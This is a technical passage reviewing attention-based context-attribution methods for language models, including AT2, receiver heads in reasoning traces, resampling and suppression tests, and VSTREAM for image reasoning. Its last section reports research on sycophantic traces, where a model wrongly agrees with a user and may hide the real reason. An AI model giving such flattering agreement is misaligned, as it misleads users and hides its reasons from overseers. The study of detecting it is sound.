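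The sum in AT2's formula causes a further problem when sentences are redundant. Suppose two sentences both say that the key is in the cellar, and the log-odds of "cellar" are 3 if at least one is visible and −1 if neither is. Fitting the scores to random deletions gives each sentence a score of 2. The scores then predict that hiding one sentence lowers the log-odds by 2, when it changes nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 ignores such interactions. They also point out that a model attends to text relevant to all the likely next tokens. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to text relevant to both, whichever word it goes on to write.

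### Checking an answer's sources

A passage can support an answer without having influenced it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a programming manual that correctly says a command works in an older version of a software library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage scores near zero. The top-k drop and the LDS cannot reveal this problem because they also rely on deletion.

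Trinh and colleagues tested four deletion-based and related methods on models before and after further training on the relevant knowledge. In Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the rankings from before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They call the attributions unfaithful. That seems too harsh if the aim is to measure influence, since a model that has learned a fact depends less on a passage that states it. But the change in rankings is a serious problem for a reader who wants to see the passage anyway to verify the answer. They didn't test AT2, but it probably shares the weakness because it learns to predict the same kind of deletion effect.

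In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) measured support directly, using questions whose complete evidence they knew. In their example, one document says Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. An answer that gives the date of the coup in the capital needs to cite both documents, although only one contains the date.

On two datasets not used for development, citations selected using attention were at least 10% better in relative terms than the ones the models wrote themselves. Attention worked less well when the answer required complex reasoning, or when it was short and didn't quote the text. It worked better when Buchmann and Gurevych left out the tokens of the model's written reasoning. This is probably another effect of relays, since a model that has copied a fact into its reasoning can attend to the copy instead of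 the document.

AT2 is a good way to pick a few passages out of a long text when checking sources. A reader still has to check whether those passages support the answer, and a passage with a low score may also support it.

### Receiver heads in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. The trace is also earlier text, so we can ask which of its steps mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied AT2 to traces from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B and got results much like those for documents.

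Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked instead for heads that keep returning to a few sentences. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 heads, and 20 traces from ten difficult maths problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four further on, and took the kurtosis of these amounts:

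kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]²

Here x is the attention that one sentence receives. Kurtosis is high when a few values are far from the rest. If one sentence in 100 gets extra attention and the other 99 get equal amounts, the kurtosis is about 98. It falls to about 18 if five sentences share the extra attention equally, and to 1 if 50 do.

Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads". The heads' scores on half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so the pattern is fairly stable. Receiver heads attended most to sentences containing plans, expressions of doubt or checks of earlier work, and little to sentences containing calculations.

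Kurtosis doesn't depend on how much attention a head gives to the trace in total. A head that puts 95% of its attention on a sink outside the trace can still be a receiver head if the remaining 5% is concentrated on a few sentences.

The top 16 receiver heads tended to attend more to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs. But random pairs of heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. If heads overlap this much in other models too, a lot of weight could move between AT2's coefficients with little change in its predictions.

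#### Reasoning models and base models

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether reasoning models concentrate their attention more by running the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B, which had no reasoning training. The most attended sentences got 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. But they found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The reasoning model had also written the traces itself, which could explain part of the difference in Qwen.

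#### Ablating receiver heads

They then ablated receiver heads while the model solved 32 problems, 16 times each. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads in each layer, chosen at random where possible:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

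Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Ablating 512 receiver heads lowered the score by 36.4 points, compared with 26.8 points for 512 control heads. This gap of 9.6 points was statistically significant (p = 0.02), so receiver heads seem to matter more than others. But ablating the control heads produced about three quarters of the same drop, so most of it comes from removing a quarter of the model's heads, whichever ones they are.

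For retrieval heads, by contrast, Wu and colleagues needed to mask only about 5% to make needle tests fail. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors. It is also possible that receiver heads aren't that important. A list of 512 heads goes far down the ranking, so the experiment provides little evidence about the few heads with the most extreme kurtosis.

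### Comparing attention with resampling and suppression

Bogdan and colleagues compared the attention from receiver heads, which is cheap to measure, with two interventions.

The first is resampling, in which they cut the trace off just before a sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. They did the same from just after the sentence and compared the two sets of final answers. In the first set, they kept only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, because a paraphrase reveals little about whether the original mattered.

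In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was initially heading for 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. Sentence 13 then proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply. An older test, which makes the model answer immediately at each point, didn't detect this sentence's importance because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

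The second intervention is attention suppression, which hides one sentence from every head in every layer and measures how much the predicted probabilities change at each later sentence. Suppression is meant to isolate direct effects, since the rest of the trace stays the same. Resampling also includes indirect effects, because a new sentence can change everything that follows.

| Tests compared | Average rank correlation |
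|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Attention from receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The correlations are consistent but small. The one between suppression and resampling was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, but even a correlation of 0.34 means that one ranking accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between the two interventions substantial, because the interventions measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. That is a fair defence of the tests, but it doesn't make attention a good substitute for either of them. A sentence that receiver heads attend to strongly may well not matter when resampled.

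Some of the agreement could come from position alone. When a sentence appears later, attention is divided among more sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues left out the closest pairs but made no further correction for position. They say exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidated their findings.

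Distance seems to be a bigger problem for suppression. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used traces in which annotators or language models had marked which earlier steps each step builds on. For QwQ-32B on competition maths, suppression scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than picking the nearest steps. The scores therefore shouldn't be read as a map of the argument, though they aren't necessarily wrong. The annotated links describe the logic of the text, and the model may have computed its next step some other way.

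*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises a different objection, that suppression measures how much the whole range of predicted tokens changes rather than how much less likely the model becomes to write the sentence it actually wrote. Hiding a sentence might mostly shift probability among words the model was never going to choose. Suppression also hides only one sentence at a time, so it can miss the effect of a conclusion that the trace states twice.

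### Images in reasoning models

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended AT2's approach to reasoning models that take images as input. Its method, VSTREAM, divides an image into regions, usually 16 to 128, that roughly match objects or blocks of text. It then learns one weight per head to predict how much hiding a region would lower the probability of each reasoning step. As with AT2, training uses 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each.

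They tested four models on maths, science, documents, code and general questions. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP, a more elaborate gradient method | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

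VSTREAM is about as accurate as the best slower methods and up to 117 times as fast, so users can see the relevant regions while the model is still reasoning. Random scores reach an LDS of 0.31, probably for the same reason that average attention reached 0.8 in the example about Mara. Average attention is barely informative when measured against this random baseline.

The weights transferred less well than AT2's. When Kang and colleagues trained on one type of task and tested on another, the LDS fell from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65. Training on a mixture of tasks brought it back up.

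VSTREAM may also be least reliable where people need it most, in traces that end in a wrong answer. In those traces, its predictions matched the real effects of deletion less and less from about a fifth of the way through. Kang and colleagues had trained it only on examples the models answered correctly. They suggest using the drop as an early warning, but detecting it requires the real deletions that VSTREAM is meant to avoid.

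A second warning sign, which can be measured without deletions, is that the predicted importance of the regions shifted back and forth more in failed traces. Thirty percent of the way through a trace, this shifting predicted failure with an AUC of 0.69 (chance is 0.5). That is too weak to judge a single answer, but it could help decide which traces to check first.

### Checking a model's stated reasoning

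Suppose a trace includes a step as the stated reason for its conclusion. If resampling that step changes the conclusion, the step mattered. High attention to the step is much weaker evidence. Attention is mainly useful for choosing which steps to resample, since resampling every sentence of a 144-sentence trace 100 times takes 14,400 continuations.

It is harder to draw a conclusion if resampling changes nothing. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested the importance of sentences in traces where the model wrongly agreed with the user and in traces where it answered correctly. At least one sentence was highly important in 87% of the sycophantic traces, compared with 13% of the correct ones. In most correct traces, several steps supported the answer, so none was essential. A stated reason can therefore be genuine and still appear unimportant when tested alone.

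The important sentences in sycophantic traces tended to come early, most often 5–15% of the way through, and contained the word "user" ten times as often as those in correct traces. In these cases, the trace contains evidence of what went wrong. If the model instead agrees with the user because of a habit from training that its trace doesn't mention, none of these methods can score that reason, because there is no sentence to hide or resample.
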